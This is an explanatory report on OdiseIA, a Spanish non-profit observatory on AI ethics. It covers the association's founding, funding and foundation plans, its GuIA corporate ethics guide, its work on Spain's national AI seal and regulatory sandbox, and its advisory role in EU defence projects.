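# OdiseIA: Spain's observatory on the social and ethical impact of AI

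## What is OdiseIA, who runs it and who pays for it?

OdiseIA is a Spanish non-profit association that studies how artificial intelligence affects people and advises companies and public bodies on using it responsibly. Its full name is the Observatorio del Impacto Social y Ético de la Inteligencia Artificial (Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence). The short name combines *odisea*, Spanish for "odyssey", with IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. The association launched in Madrid in September 2019. Since then it has written good-practice guides for companies, called GuIA, run a project with Google.org on AI and vulnerable groups, taught courses, and helped the Spanish government prepare for the EU's AI law. Its president is Idoia Salazar, a journalist and university professor, and its chief executive is Richard Benjamins, who used to head AI at the telecoms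 company Telefónica. The government's similarly named observatory, OBISAL, is a separate body.

### The law and the government bodies around it

Much of OdiseIA's public work concerns the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding access to essential services. It also requires each member state to name supervisory authorities and provide a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test compliance on real systems.

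Spain's main authority is AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, in A Coruña. The Act applies directly in Spain, but the country has no AI governance law of its own. *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026) notes that the government's bill lapsed when parliament dissolved in October 2026.

SEDIA, the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, is the government department in charge of AI policy. OdiseIA worked under SEDIA on the sandbox and on AESIA's procedures.

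The ENIA is Spain's National AI Strategy of 2020. One of its six axes is ethics and regulation, and it included plans for a national AI seal, a quality mark for AI systems. The government also named a set of university chairs after the strategy, and Salazar holds one.

### The founding

OdiseIA held its launch on 17 September 2019 at Google's campus in Madrid. The fullest account of the event is a favourable one from the Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation whose director joined OdiseIA's first board. The foundation called OdiseIA the first observatory of its kind in Spain and an independent association in which companies, universities, institutions and private individuals would watch over the good use of AI.

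Rafael Rodrigo Montero, secretary general for the coordination of science policy at the science ministry, and Francisco Polo, secretary of state for digital advancement, attended the launch. SEDIA, which later became OdiseIA's main government partner, took over from Polo's department a few months afterwards. Officials go to a lot of launches, so their attendance proves little more than that OdiseIA had good contacts.

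The first board included:

- Idoia Salazar, journalist, researcher and lecturer at CEU San Pablo, a private Catholic university in Madrid
- Richard Benjamins, then in charge of the responsible use of AI at Telefónica
- Jesús Avezuela, director general of the Fundación Pablo VI and a lawyer at the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body
- Mar Cabra, a journalist with a long list of international awards
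- Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, an air force colonel and defence ministry analyst who specialises in cybersecurity and autonomous weapons
- Asunción Gómez, professor of computer science and AI at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid
- Mónica Villas, an engineer formerly at IBM

The group is well connected and unusually mixed for a technology association, but nobody on the list came from a trade union, a consumer organisation or a group representing people subject to automated decisions.

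Salazar gave her reasons for founding OdiseIA in an essay for the Fundación Pablo VI. She wanted to prevent harm, but she was also worried about a new Luddism. She argued that society will be slow to benefit from AI if public discussion stays fixed on machines replacing humans, but that people who see it used responsibly will probably welcome it and lose their prejudices. She wanted engineers to check the data behind their systems for bias by race, sex or ideology, and she wanted people to keep the final decision. She also thought that general rules are seldom valid and that each case should be judged in its context, which partly explains why OdiseIA later wrote separate guides for different industries.

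So from the start OdiseIA has had two aims, to make AI safer for the people it affects and to make the public more willing to accept it. These aims are mostly compatible, but they would conflict where the right advice was not to build a system. Salazar did allow for that case. She wrote that the question is whether we should let algorithms decide important matters on their own, not merely whether they will be able to.

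OdiseIA took a more practical approach when it presented its plans for 2020 at CEU San Pablo. Only one of the 35 companies in Spain's Ibex stock index discussed ethics and AI in its annual report, according to the Fundación Pablo VI's account. OdiseIA planned to advise companies, public bodies and universities, and to publicise good practice. Avezuela already supported regulation at this early stage, telling the audience that the state "cannot give up regulating" the technology.

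### Salazar and Benjamins

Salazar is OdiseIA's public face. She has a doctorate, teaches at CEU San Pablo and leads a research group there on the social impact of AI and robotics. She has written four books on AI and was a founding member of the journal *AI and Ethics*. She also advises the European Parliament's AI observatory. In May 2025 she gave evidence to the Spanish Senate's committee on science, innovation and universities.

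Accounts of her role in Spain's official AI projects differ slightly. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Goteo, OdiseIA told potential donors that she "guides the development" of the sandbox and the national seal. The profile in MIT Sloan Management Review describes her as "working on" both, a more modest claim and probably a safer one.

Benjamins has a doctorate in cognitive science and more than 150 scientific publications. At Telefónica he rose to chief AI officer and started a programme called "AI for Society and Environment". He served on a European Commission expert group on sharing company data with governments, and he now sits on UNESCO's AI Business Council and the advisory board of the Vatican's Center for Digital Culture. He was still a Telefónica executive when he helped to found OdiseIA, and Telefónica has since worked with the association to select the ten best AI initiatives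 with ethical impact. He had left his Telefónica job by the time of the Goteo appeal.

According to the same appeal, the two of them lead OdiseIA "together with the full Board of Directors". It does not name the other board members.

### Members and partners

OdiseIA has both individual and institutional members. The Fundación Pablo VI counted more than 150 Spanish and foreign experts in the association, including the well-known AI researcher Nuria Oliver, when OdiseIA signed a cooperation agreement with CEU San Pablo some time after the launch. In the Goteo appeal, OdiseIA describes a network of more than 500. That network may include non-members, and OdiseIA does not break the figure down, so the growth may be smaller than it looks.

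When the CEU agreement was made, OdiseIA's institutional members included the consultancy PwC, the lawyers' mutual insurer Mutualidad de la Abogacía, and the Colegio de Registradores, the professional body of Spain's property and company registrars. Corresponsables, a media outlet on corporate responsibility, also joined. Consultancies such as PwC sell advice on AI compliance, so they stand to gain when companies start to worry about it.

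OdiseIA has especially close ties with CEU San Pablo. Their agreement covers joint research, training and other projects, and they set up a four-person committee to oversee it. Salazar and Avezuela represented OdiseIA, and two deans represented the university. Salazar is also on the university's staff, so three of the four members were affiliated with CEU San Pablo.

OdiseIA also says that UNESCO recognises it as a civil society organisation for AI ethics and that it is connected to UNESCO's academic network on AI ethics and policy. Going by OdiseIA's description, these ties show standing in the field but do not mean that UNESCO has checked the association's work or finances.

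### Where the money comes from

In the Goteo appeal OdiseIA set out what it had done so far. The list is an advertisement, and it does not mark which items brought in money. Reading it for likely payers, and adding the institutional members, gives roughly this picture:

- **Members.** Individuals and institutions belong to the association, and the GuIA guides have sponsors of their own.
- **Company philanthropy.** Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the cAIre project on vulnerable groups.
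- **Public contracts.** OdiseIA worked with SEDIA on AESIA's procedures and on the design and running of the sandbox.
- **European defence research.** OdiseIA advises on the ethics of military AI in two projects under the European Defence Fund, COMMANDS and HYDEF. The second is about defence against hypersonic missiles.
- **Teaching.** It has given training modules for a National Police academy, the Complutense University of Madrid, Fundación Telefónica, the finance ministry and SEDIA itself.
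- **Joint reports.** Partners have included the energy company Moeve (formerly Cepsa), the industrial data association INDESIA and the culture ministry.

OdiseIA gives no amounts for any of these in the appeal, so an outsider can't tell whether it lives mainly off its members, Google or the state. That matters a good deal, because an association with 500 small contributors can annoy any one of them without risking much of its income. If most of the budget came from SEDIA, OdiseIA would put that money at risk by criticising it.

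Small donors have not sustained OdiseIA. It had run one earlier crowdfunding campaign on Goteo, called #SumateaOdiseIA. Punt TIC, the Catalan government's network of public computer centres, told its readers that the contributions would let OdiseIA "become an independent association", although the launch announcement had already described it as one.

### From association to foundation

OdiseIA's second campaign had a bigger aim, to set up a foundation named OdiseIA4Good. The name came from a hackathon on AI for vulnerable groups that OdiseIA had held in February 2025 at the Fundación Pablo VI, with Google.org's support and the King of Spain as honorary president.

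If registered as a foundation, OdiseIA4Good would give individual experts less say than the association does and would answer to the state for its accounts. The members of a Spanish association vote in an assembly and choose its board. A foundation has no members, and trustees run it with money that its founders have permanently committed to a purpose of general interest. A public supervisor, the Protectorado, oversees the trustees, who must send it accounts and a plan of activities every year. An ordinary association must present its accounts to its own assembly.

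OdiseIA began as an observatory, with some advice and education on the side. In the appeal, it gave the foundation a new mission, to "develop and implement AI solutions" for problems such as poverty, health and education, alongside research into AI's possible harms. It also planned to finance research and help entrepreneurs who use AI for the collective good. Building and funding AI systems would give the foundation a stake in their success, which an observatory doesn't have.

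OdiseIA told donors that the law required a minimum capital of €30,000. This is roughly right, but Spain's Foundations Act of 2002 presumes €30,000 to be enough and lets founders pay in a quarter at the start and the rest within five years, so OdiseIA could have started with €7,500. BOE (2009), the state gazette, records that an unrelated foundation called Odisea Linfa registered with €30,000 of capital and only €7,500 of it paid in.

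Instead it asked the public for a minimum of €33,000, all listed as capital, and ideally €53,000, with the difference going to a website, legal advice, branding, impact measurement and running costs. Donors could give between €10 and €5,000. Those who gave at least €100 would get a vote on the year's priorities, and those who gave at least €250 could put their name to a chapter or section. For €2,500 a company could display a "Supporter" seal, which OdiseIA said would strengthen its reputation as an ally of ethical innovation. This is an uncomfortable thing for an ethics organisation to sell, because the seal required a donation but OdiseIA listed no check on how the company used AI.

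No company bought one. When Goteo archived the campaign on 31 March 2026, it stood at €172 (about £150), or half a percent of the minimum. The money came from four backers, one of whom gave €150.

If each of the 500 experts in the network had given €66, the campaign would have reached its minimum. Its failure suggests that the network has fewer than 500 active members, or that hardly anyone heard about the appeal. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since campaigns like this rarely raise money unless someone promotes them hard. The founders may also have found the capital elsewhere and let the campaign expire.

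Someone has carried on with the plan. OdiseIA (2026) published a press release on 5 October through a new OdiseIA4Good website, whose logo reads "Fundación OdiseIA4Good". The release presents OdiseIA4Good as a working organisation with projects in Europe, America, Africa and Asia, and Salazar as its "president and CEO". It does not include a registration date or the source of the capital.

A Spanish foundation acquires legal personality only when it enters the register. Before that, the founders must draft statutes, obtain a certificate that the name is available, and go to a bank and a notary, according to a guide by the Spanish foundations' association, AEF (2025). The state gazette publishes registrations of foundations under national supervision, and searches there found no notice for OdiseIA4Good. It could still be registered regionally, as foundations that work mainly in one region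 are. The foundation's legal existence and the identity of whoever paid for it remain unconfirmed.

The association seems to be continuing alongside OdiseIA4Good. In the October release, the two jointly launch a campaign called OdiseIA4Human, yet the closing note describes OdiseIA4Good as the "evolution" of OdiseIA and credits it with the UNESCO recognition that the association had claimed a few months earlier. The press has continued to identify Salazar with the older organisation. In September, *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* (Casado, 2026) named only OdiseIA beside her in the headline, and in December *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026) called her director of the observatory. The Goteo appeal listed Benjamins as chief executive of OdiseIA, and the release mentions no post for him in the new body.

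The same small group probably now works under two names, the association and the newer foundation, with the foundation becoming more prominent. It matters which of them signs the contracts, because the foundation has a duty to file accounts with the Protectorado, and that duty won't cover government and company money if it still goes to the association.

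## What do its guides tell companies to do?

OdiseIA gives its fullest advice to companies in *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, a 230-page guide to good practice dated February 2022. OdiseIA asks companies to choose ethical principles that suit their industry, estimate how much harm a system could do, train their staff, and check each project with a questionnaire and software tools. It also tells them not to use AI for a purpose if they can't reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

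This advice is sensible, but about two thirds of the guide summarizes how four large technology companies describe their own methods, and two of those companies helped pay for it.

### How OdiseIA made the guide

OdiseIA launched the GuIA programme at an online event on 27 November 2020. Carme Artigas, then head of SEDIA, spoke alongside managers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica. Benjamins said that ethical principles were multiplying, and that companies found it hard to tell which ones suited their sector and had little shared experience of applying them (Panorama Audiovisual, 2020).

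According to Panorama Audiovisual, OdiseIA planned to hold workshops with companies and public bodies from different sectors and present a guide with their use cases in October 2021. By the time the first guide came out, four months late, OdiseIA had moved the work on sectors to a second phase. The guide is therefore narrower than planned and relies on three suppliers of AI, plus Telefónica.

PwC's Spanish firm did much of the work. It offered to do the job for free, won it over several other proposals and started in June 2021. OdiseIA lists 25 contributors from PwC and 13 of its own. PwC, Google and Microsoft also sponsored the programme, but OdiseIA does not give the amounts.

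In July 2021 the team identified 150 ethics initiatives from around the world and analysed 27 of them in detail. OdiseIA chose the 27 for variety and acknowledges that it may have left out some relevant ones. Seven came from governments and intergovernmental bodies, five from independent associations, four from private organisations and eleven from a mixed group labelled "academics and independent professionals", although it includes the European Commission. Three of the four private documents were by Google, Microsoft and PwC, the guide's sponsors.

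OdiseIA drew eight principles from these documents. It calls them the most widely used but publishes no count. The list shows no obvious sign of the sponsors' influence. Seven of the principles closely match themes that Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard found in 36 sets of principles in 2020. OdiseIA left out their remaining theme, professional responsibility, and added environmental sustainability.

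### The eight principles and their laws

OdiseIA defines each principle and lists the laws that already applied to it in 2022. In the table, GDPR stands for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

| Principle | What OdiseIA means by it | Main binding law it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | Protect people's privacy throughout the system's life, and use sound data that suit the purpose | GDPR; EU Charter of Fundamental Rights; Council of Europe Convention 108 |
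| Security, reliability and accuracy | The system works correctly, gives reproducible results, harms nobody and withstands attacks | 2016 directive on network security; 2019 cybersecurity regulation; GDPR |
| Responsibility and accountability | Prevent harm, and make sure that an identifiable person or organisation answers for failures | 1985 directive on defective products; GDPR |
| Transparency and explainability | A human can understand how the system gets its data and reaches decisions, even if that takes an expert | GDPR; 2016 directive on police data |
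| Justice | Treat people as equals, avoid bias, include those who usually miss out and share the benefits | EU equal-treatment directives; European Convention on Human Rights; GDPR |
| Human control and oversight | A human takes part at some point in the decision, and people know when they are dealing with AI | GDPR; EU rules on terrorist content and child abuse online |
| Human values and rights | AI serves human welfare, and its benefits outweigh its harms | Treaty on European Union; EU Charter; GDPR |
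| Environmental sustainability | Save energy, deal responsibly with old hardware and try to benefit the environment | Aarhus Convention; GDPR |

The GDPR appears under all eight principles. This reflects the law in 2022, when Europe had no law specific to AI and data protection law had to fill the gap. Some principles had very little law behind them. For environmental sustainability, OdiseIA cites the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a say in environmental decisions, and a GDPR article that lets non-profits represent people in data protection cases, but neither limits how much electricity an AI system may use.

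The legal chapters are the most original part of the guide, and a company lawyer could have used them, with some care, as a checklist. OdiseIA writes that under existing product liability law a manufacturer pays only if someone can show fault or negligence. The 1985 directive it cites removed that requirement. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A developer who trusted the guide on this point would underestimate the risk of being sued.

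### Ethics, law and the decision not to use AI

OdiseIA defines ethics as a set of voluntary norms, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. These norms are also stricter than the law, since the public may think a company's conduct unethical even when it is legal.

The line between ethics and law moves over time. In OdiseIA's account, a new technology causes some harm, the public and the press argue about it, and legislators eventually turn part of the ethics into law. The GDPR did this for transparency by requiring companies to explain in plain language how they use people's data. OdiseIA correctly expected the AI Act to do the same for AI by 2024, and it urged companies to prepare early.

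It recommends that they go through three steps for each use of AI:

1. **Choose the principles that matter most in the industry.** Robustness and safety come first in a factory, while a hospital has more need of explanations.
2. **Estimate the harm if something goes wrong.** The company should consider how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect and how likely it is. A bad film recommendation is a nuisance, but a missed cancer can kill.
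3. **Apply "ethics by design".** This means adopting principles, training employees, giving project teams a questionnaire with recommendations, providing technical tools, and setting up rules for who decides what over the system's whole life.

If the company can't correct or avoid the unacceptable risks it has found, OdiseIA writes, it should not use AI in that case. Here OdiseIA puts its aim of making AI safer ahead of its aim of making people accept it.

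OdiseIA's guidance is weak on what counts as an "unacceptable" risk because it doesn't provide a scale for severity, a way to combine the three factors or a threshold above which a company should stop. Two companies could follow the same steps for the same system and reach opposite conclusions, and the one that had already spent money on it would probably find the risk acceptable.

### An example: screening job applicants

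Suppose an insurer wants AI to sort job applications and reject the weakest. The insurer and its figures are fictional, but the advice comes from the guide except where noted.

Justice is the principle most at stake. The system learns from the insurer's past decisions, so if the insurer mostly hired men, the system may learn to favor them. OdiseIA's chapter on Google includes a nearly identical case.

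OdiseIA warns that removing the applicant's sex from the data is not legally enough, because other details, such as where people live or how they behave, can reveal it. OdiseIA also suggests that EU judges look for a disadvantage of around 80 to 90% before they call a neutral-looking rule discriminatory, though a smaller one may count if it lasts. The EU's Court of Justice has never set a fixed threshold, so the insurer can't rely on this figure.

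The list of laws has a bigger gap, because it leaves out Directive 2006/54, which covers equal treatment of men and women at work. For an employer worried about bias against women, this is the first EU law to read. A footnote elsewhere in the chapter alludes to it, and the list does include directives on equal treatment of men and women in social security and in access to goods and services.

If the system rejects people without human involvement, the GDPR also gives applicants the right to have a person review the decision.

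Next, OdiseIA passes on Google's advice to compare error rates between groups, because the average can be good even when the result for one group is bad. If 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply, and the system wrongly rejects 200 of the men and 350 of the women, the error rate among qualified applicants is 27.5% overall, but 20% for men and 35% for women. A qualified woman is then 1.75 times as likely as a qualified man to be wrongly rejected.

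For this kind of problem, OdiseIA lists AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit. The toolkit can measure such gaps and reduce them, for instance by weighting some training examples more heavily (this explanation is not from the guide). The insurer still has to decide what counts as fair. It could aim for equal error rates or for inviting equal shares of men and women, and these aims may produce different shortlists. OdiseIA accepts that no standard definition exists, and it warns that a correction must be necessary and proportionate or it may itself discriminate.

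Somebody then has to act on the result, and the model for this is Telefónica. The manager responsible for a product fills in an online questionnaire during the design phase and again later. The questions cover correlations in the data, the effect on people's lives, and sensitive variables such as sex and nationality. If the answers raise doubts, the manager consults a "Responsible AI Champion", an employee who has this role alongside an ordinary job. The champion can pass a hard case to a central team, which can pass it to the company's Responsible Business Office.

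At the insurer, the manager would report the gap of 15 percentage points, and the champion would propose a remedy or send the case upwards. But this works only if the manager looks for the gap. Telefónica chose escalation on demand over approval from above because it assumed that everyone wants to build ethical AI. Perhaps most people do, but deadlines could still keep them from checking. OdiseIA reports that Telefónica had trained more than 3,500 employees, but not how many projects the system had changed or stopped, which would be a better test of the system.

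At the end of the chapter on justice, OdiseIA recommends that once an AI system has proved fair, people should heed its conclusions and not apply human criteria that could lead to injustice. This advice has some merit, because a prejudiced recruiter can make a fair system's results unfair. However, the next principle is human oversight, and if the insurer's recruiters have been told to trust the system, they will be slow to notice when it goes wrong. OdiseIA doesn't explain how to reconcile this advice with human oversight.

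### Whose advice is it?

Of the guide's 230 pages, 51 are about Google's approach, 46 about IBM's, 43 about Microsoft's and 10 about Telefónica's. OdiseIA's own chapters on the principles and the law take up about 40.

OdiseIA says it started with technology companies because they come first in the supply chain and make many of the products that other companies use. This is reasonable, because a flaw in one supplier's model can reach thousands of customers, and in 2022 the big suppliers had more experience with fairness tools than almost anyone else in Spain.

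Most Spanish companies buy or adapt AI, and they need different advice from those that build it. A small firm has no central ethics team and probably no data scientist. It needs to know what to ask a supplier, what to put in the contract and when not to buy. Telefónica's promise to check the logic and data of its own suppliers is a partial model, but few customers have Telefónica's bargaining power. The contributors all came from OdiseIA, PwC and the four companies. They included no groups representing the people AI is used to judge, and neither did OdiseIA's first board.

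OdiseIA also chose not to assess what the companies told it. It describes these chapters as a summary "without interpretations", based on working sessions and the companies' public information. So the reader learns what Google recommends, but not whether Google follows its own advice or whether a rival's tool works better.

As a result, the guide's chapters disagree about how far to trust companies, and OdiseIA leaves the disagreement unresolved. The chapter on Google says that self-regulation and co-regulation will remain the most effective approach to the great majority of AI problems, and that regulators should be cautious about new liability rules. In its own chapters, OdiseIA wants stronger law. It asks for measures to force companies to design systems that don't discriminate, access to systems so that victims can prove their case, and specific rights for people affected by AI. A guide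 more independent of its sponsors would have discussed this disagreement.

The sponsors evidently didn't stop OdiseIA from stating its position. It even warns that vague talk of ethics can whitewash AI systems. The problem is more that it held the suppliers to a lower standard of scrutiny than the law.

### What has gone out of date

The guide describes the AI Act as a proposal and lists it under "recommendations". The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, with different article numbers and much new content. The insurer in the example would no longer have to work out for itself whether its system is risky, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. OdiseIA had criticised the draft for containing no specific guarantees for the people affected. The final text partly addresses this by giving them a right to complain to the authorities and, for many high-risk systems, a right to an explanation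 of the decision.

A new EU directive on defective products, which explicitly covers software, also replaces the 1985 one for products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The guide includes Google's commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but Google dropped that commitment from its principles in February 2025.

Generative AI is a more serious gap. OdiseIA finished the guide nine months before ChatGPT came out, and its chapters on principles mention machine-made images, sound and news only briefly, mainly to argue that people should know when they are dealing with AI. Much of the practical advice is written for companies that train their own model or can at least see the data. Google's recommendations include inspecting the raw training data for errors and using the simplest model that does the job. A company that rents access to a large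 language model can't fully do either. It can still test the results for different groups of people, so the advice on comparing error rates remains more useful than the advice on data.

Companies now have official material on the legal requirements. AESIA's *Guía de datos y gobernanza de datos*, for example, gives practical, non-binding recommendations on data, in line with the AI Act. The official material is the better starting point for a company that wants to comply. GuIA is useful mainly for the wider ethical questions and for Telefónica's example of how to organise the work.

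### The sector guides

OdiseIA knew a general guide would not be enough, so it planned to adapt GuIA to ten sectors within 18 months, with more than 50 companies working in groups of about five. Each group would pick real business uses of AI and work out which principles, laws and tools applied to them. This could have fixed the guide's main weakness, since most participants would have been users of AI.

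OdiseIA started with insurance because it is heavily regulated, health because it benefits society, and advertising because people are sensitive about how companies use their data. Mapfre, Generali, the hospital group Quirónsalud and six other organisations had signed up by February 2022. OdiseIA was also leading an ethics group at INDESIA with Telefónica and Microsoft.

It is unclear how much of this plan OdiseIA carried out. Two searches found none of the ten sector guides, but they may be somewhere search engines don't reach, such as the LinkedIn channel OdiseIA set up to share them.

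Evidence that companies use the general guide is also thin. Its success story is Telefónica, which published its AI principles in 2018 and built its system before the guide existed, so the company influenced the guide, not the reverse. OdiseIA also reports that more than 100 public employees rated its AI course 8.8 out of 10 on average. But SEDIA commissioned that course in 2021, before the guide came out, and the rating shows that participants liked the teaching, not that they changed how they work. Better evidence would be a company naming a system it changed or abandoned because of GuIA.

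## What part has OdiseIA played in Spain's AI rules and the EU AI Act?

OdiseIA has helped the Spanish government prepare for the EU AI Act, mainly as a contractor. Its best-documented work is on the national AI seal, for which it and the consultancy Deloitte won a €1.6 million contract in 2023. OdiseIA says it also helped design the regulatory sandbox and AESIA's procedures, but most of the evidence for this comes from OdiseIA itself.

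OdiseIA's leaders also advise the European Parliament and speak in public about AI policy, so they comment on policies their association has helped to carry out. Being on a list of experts doesn't show that they changed the Act.

### The national AI seal

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, which then included SEDIA, awarded the seal contract on 20 July 2023. The joint venture of Deloitte and OdiseIA bid €1,644,628 and its only rival bid €1,851,398, according to BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023). EU funds paid for the contract.

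The ministry split this tender into two lots, so the gazette published two notices in October 2023. The BOE notice of 18 October covers a plan to protect vulnerable groups and another to build awareness and trust. The IT company NTT Data won that lot for €1,074,050. The notice about the seal followed on 21 October. The gazette doesn't name losing bidders, so it's unclear whether OdiseIA, which takes a special interest in vulnerable groups, also bid for the lot NTT Data won.

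Price and staffing seem to have counted for more than the content of the proposals. TED's *Spain-Madrid* (2023), a notice in the EU's procurement journal, gives the evaluation of proposals a weight of 30. It lists staff and technical resources at 70 and price also at 70, presumably because the two shared 70 points. The cheapest bid won both lots.

The notices describe the tasks only with the words "National AI seal" and a procurement code for computer audit consultancy. The designer of a quality mark generally has to decide what a system must do to earn it, what evidence counts and who checks. If the seal required an outside audit, for example, firms like Deloitte would gain a new service to sell.

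It is also unclear how the partners split the fee. The only address the notice gives for the joint venture is the Madrid tower where Deloitte has its offices, which suggests Deloitte led. But even a tenth of the contract would have brought OdiseIA about €164,000, more than five times the capital it later asked the public to give to its foundation.

The seal had probably not launched by June 2026, almost three years after the award. That month, the government's list of its main achievements in responsible AI included the EU AI Act, AESIA and the sandbox but not the seal. This is weak evidence because the list appeared in a press release about the sandbox. The World Economic Forum's undated profile of Salazar, *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, describes her as still working on the seal's design.

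The AI Act has also made the seal less necessary. High-risk systems will need the EU's CE marking, so a Spanish seal would be most useful for systems that the Act regulates lightly.

### What OdiseIA says it did for AESIA and the sandbox

In its Goteo appeal, OdiseIA lists a project with SEDIA to "define the processes" of AESIA and to design and implement the sandbox. The appeal doesn't cite a contract or give a date, partner or sum. Salazar's World Economic Forum profile also credits her with work on both, but speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, so it adds little evidence.

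The claim is plausible because AESIA was a new agency and someone had to work out how it would operate. The government approved its statute only in August 2023, in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). The title of the seal tender also mentions studies of "testing environments" for AI, although neither lot is named after them. OdiseIA's work on the sandbox may have come from that contract, but this is a guess.

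The government's descriptions of the sandbox don't mention OdiseIA. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), the press release that announced the participants, lists their sources of support as a public consultancy service, a government office and a group of technical advisers. Ministries often leave contractors out of press releases, so OdiseIA may well have done what it claims. But its role could have been anything from drafting the whole design to commenting on it.

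María González Veracruz, the head of SEDIA, appointed 40 technical advisers in June 2025, in the digital ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). They worked unpaid and had to be independent of the companies taking part. Neither Salazar nor Benjamins was among them. Asunción Gómez-Pérez, who was on OdiseIA's first board, was one of the 40, but the ministry appointed people as individuals and didn't list their affiliations.

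### How the sandbox worked

The government created the sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. It opened the first call on 20 December 2024 and took applications until 30 January 2025.

Taking part was free, but participants received no money. Each system had to be on the market or fairly close to it, and each application had to include at least one small company or startup. SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), a presentation for applicants, sets out how officials would score them out of 100:

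| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Social, business or public impact | 30 |
| Type of organisation, such as small companies and startups | 25 |
| Innovation or technical complexity | 20 |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 |
| Explainability and transparency | 5 |
| Fit with Spain's Digital Rights Charter | 5 |
| Maturity of the system | 5 |

The programme on trustworthy AI aimed to teach companies to comply, so it made some sense to award only five points for explainability rather than favour companies that already complied.

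SEDIA received 44 applications and provisionally chose 12 high-risk systems on 3 April 2025, then confirmed its selection on 30 April. One was a tool from the job site InfoJobs that ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a vacancy. Others included facial recognition for crowds, a credit-scoring system, an age check for tobacco vending machines, and an Airbus assistant that uses Google's Gemini model to answer questions about operating instructions.

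Systems for education, law enforcement and migration were also eligible, but SEDIA chose none of them. This gap matters because pupils, suspects and asylum seekers can rarely opt out of the systems that assess them.

The participants then went through five phases, which SEDIA expected to take 12 or 13 months:

1. **Training.** They took classes on the requirements and on the draft technical guides.
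2. **Diagnosis.** They looked for gaps between their system and the Act, and wrote a plan to close them, with tasks, staff and a timetable.
3. **Adaptation.** They spent about six months changing the system and testing it with users, with help from the advisers.
4. **Self-assessment.** They checked the system against each guide, declared that it complied and sent their documents to SEDIA and AESIA. They also rehearsed a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market.
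5. **Monitoring.** They planned how to detect risks once people were using the system.

As a hypothetical example, the diagnosis of a ranking tool like InfoJobs's might show that recruiters couldn't tell why a CV ranked at the bottom. The company might then add an explanation to each result, test whether recruiters understood it, and record the change in its technical file. After launch, it would have to keep watching for groups of applicants who ranked unusually low.

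Eleven of the 12 systems finished, and González Veracruz handed out diplomas on 12 June 2026. The diplomas have no legal force. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública warns on its sandbox page that taking part does not mean a system has passed a conformity assessment, and the declarations of compliance count only inside the programme. SEDIA must keep the companies' information confidential, so outsiders can't check how much any of the 11 systems improved.

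Other companies can use the resulting technical guides, which AESIA has published on its website. The guides explain the requirements for high-risk systems until Europe's technical standards are ready. If OdiseIA did help design the sandbox, its work has probably reached the most companies through these guides.

### Where the sandbox and the law stand in late 2026

At the closing event, AESIA announced that it would open new sandboxes under the government's AI bill, according to the digital ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The bill, which the government had approved on 26 May, would have let other supervisory authorities run sandboxes in their own sectors and required authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox.

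ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill worried Spain's top data protection authority, who warned that society "must be vigilant". When the bill lapsed in October, AESIA lost the national law its plan for new sandboxes relied on, but the AI Act still requires a sandbox.

The EU has delayed parts of its timetable too. De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the AI Act reached its general application date in August 2026 with new transparency duties, but that the EU had postponed protections against AI tools in areas such as employment and migration. InfoJobs and the others therefore spent a year preparing for duties that do not yet apply to them.

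That work will still be useful if the duties eventually apply. Acerete Hernández (2026) argues in *El Ómnibus no frena la regulación IA* that the delay doesn't stop regulation, and compares the relief in July to that of people who learn their exam has been moved. In September, AESIA's director rejected the idea that AI is out of control but called for more transparency and responsibility (Europa Press, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"*, 2026).

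### Advice on military AI

OdiseIA advises two European Defence Fund projects. COMMANDS deals with convoys that mix crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and HYDEF deals with hypersonic missiles.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so ethics advice matters more here than in most civilian projects. However, the fund won't pay for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control.

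OdiseIA's principle of human oversight is hard to apply to HYDEF. A hypersonic missile travels at more than five times the speed of sound and can cover 100 kilometres in about a minute. An officer who has to approve each step may be too slow, so people may have to do most of the controlling beforehand, by deciding when the system may fire and at which targets.

OdiseIA had relevant expertise from the start, because its first board included an air force colonel. But in the Goteo appeal it describes its role only as "advisory support" and gives no example of advice that the engineers followed. Advisers without a veto can make a weapon look more respectable even if they don't improve it.

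### Expert advice and public positions

Salazar and Benjamins both describe themselves as experts for the European Parliament's AI observatory, and Salazar's area is regulation and governance. Parliament negotiated the AI Act with the EU's governments, so the role could have given them a chance to be heard. Evidence that they influenced the Act would have to be more specific, such as an amendment that followed their proposal.

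Salazar addressed the science committee of Spain's Senate on 6 May 2025, during its study of AI's benefits, which the conservative People's Party (PP) had promoted. The party planned to call about a dozen experts (PP, press release, 2024), and the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste spoke in December 2024 (Senado, *Diario de Sesiones*, 2024). Salazar was probably another of those experts. If so, she contributed to a study promoted by the opposition while her association was working with a Socialist-led government, which suggests that both sides respected her.

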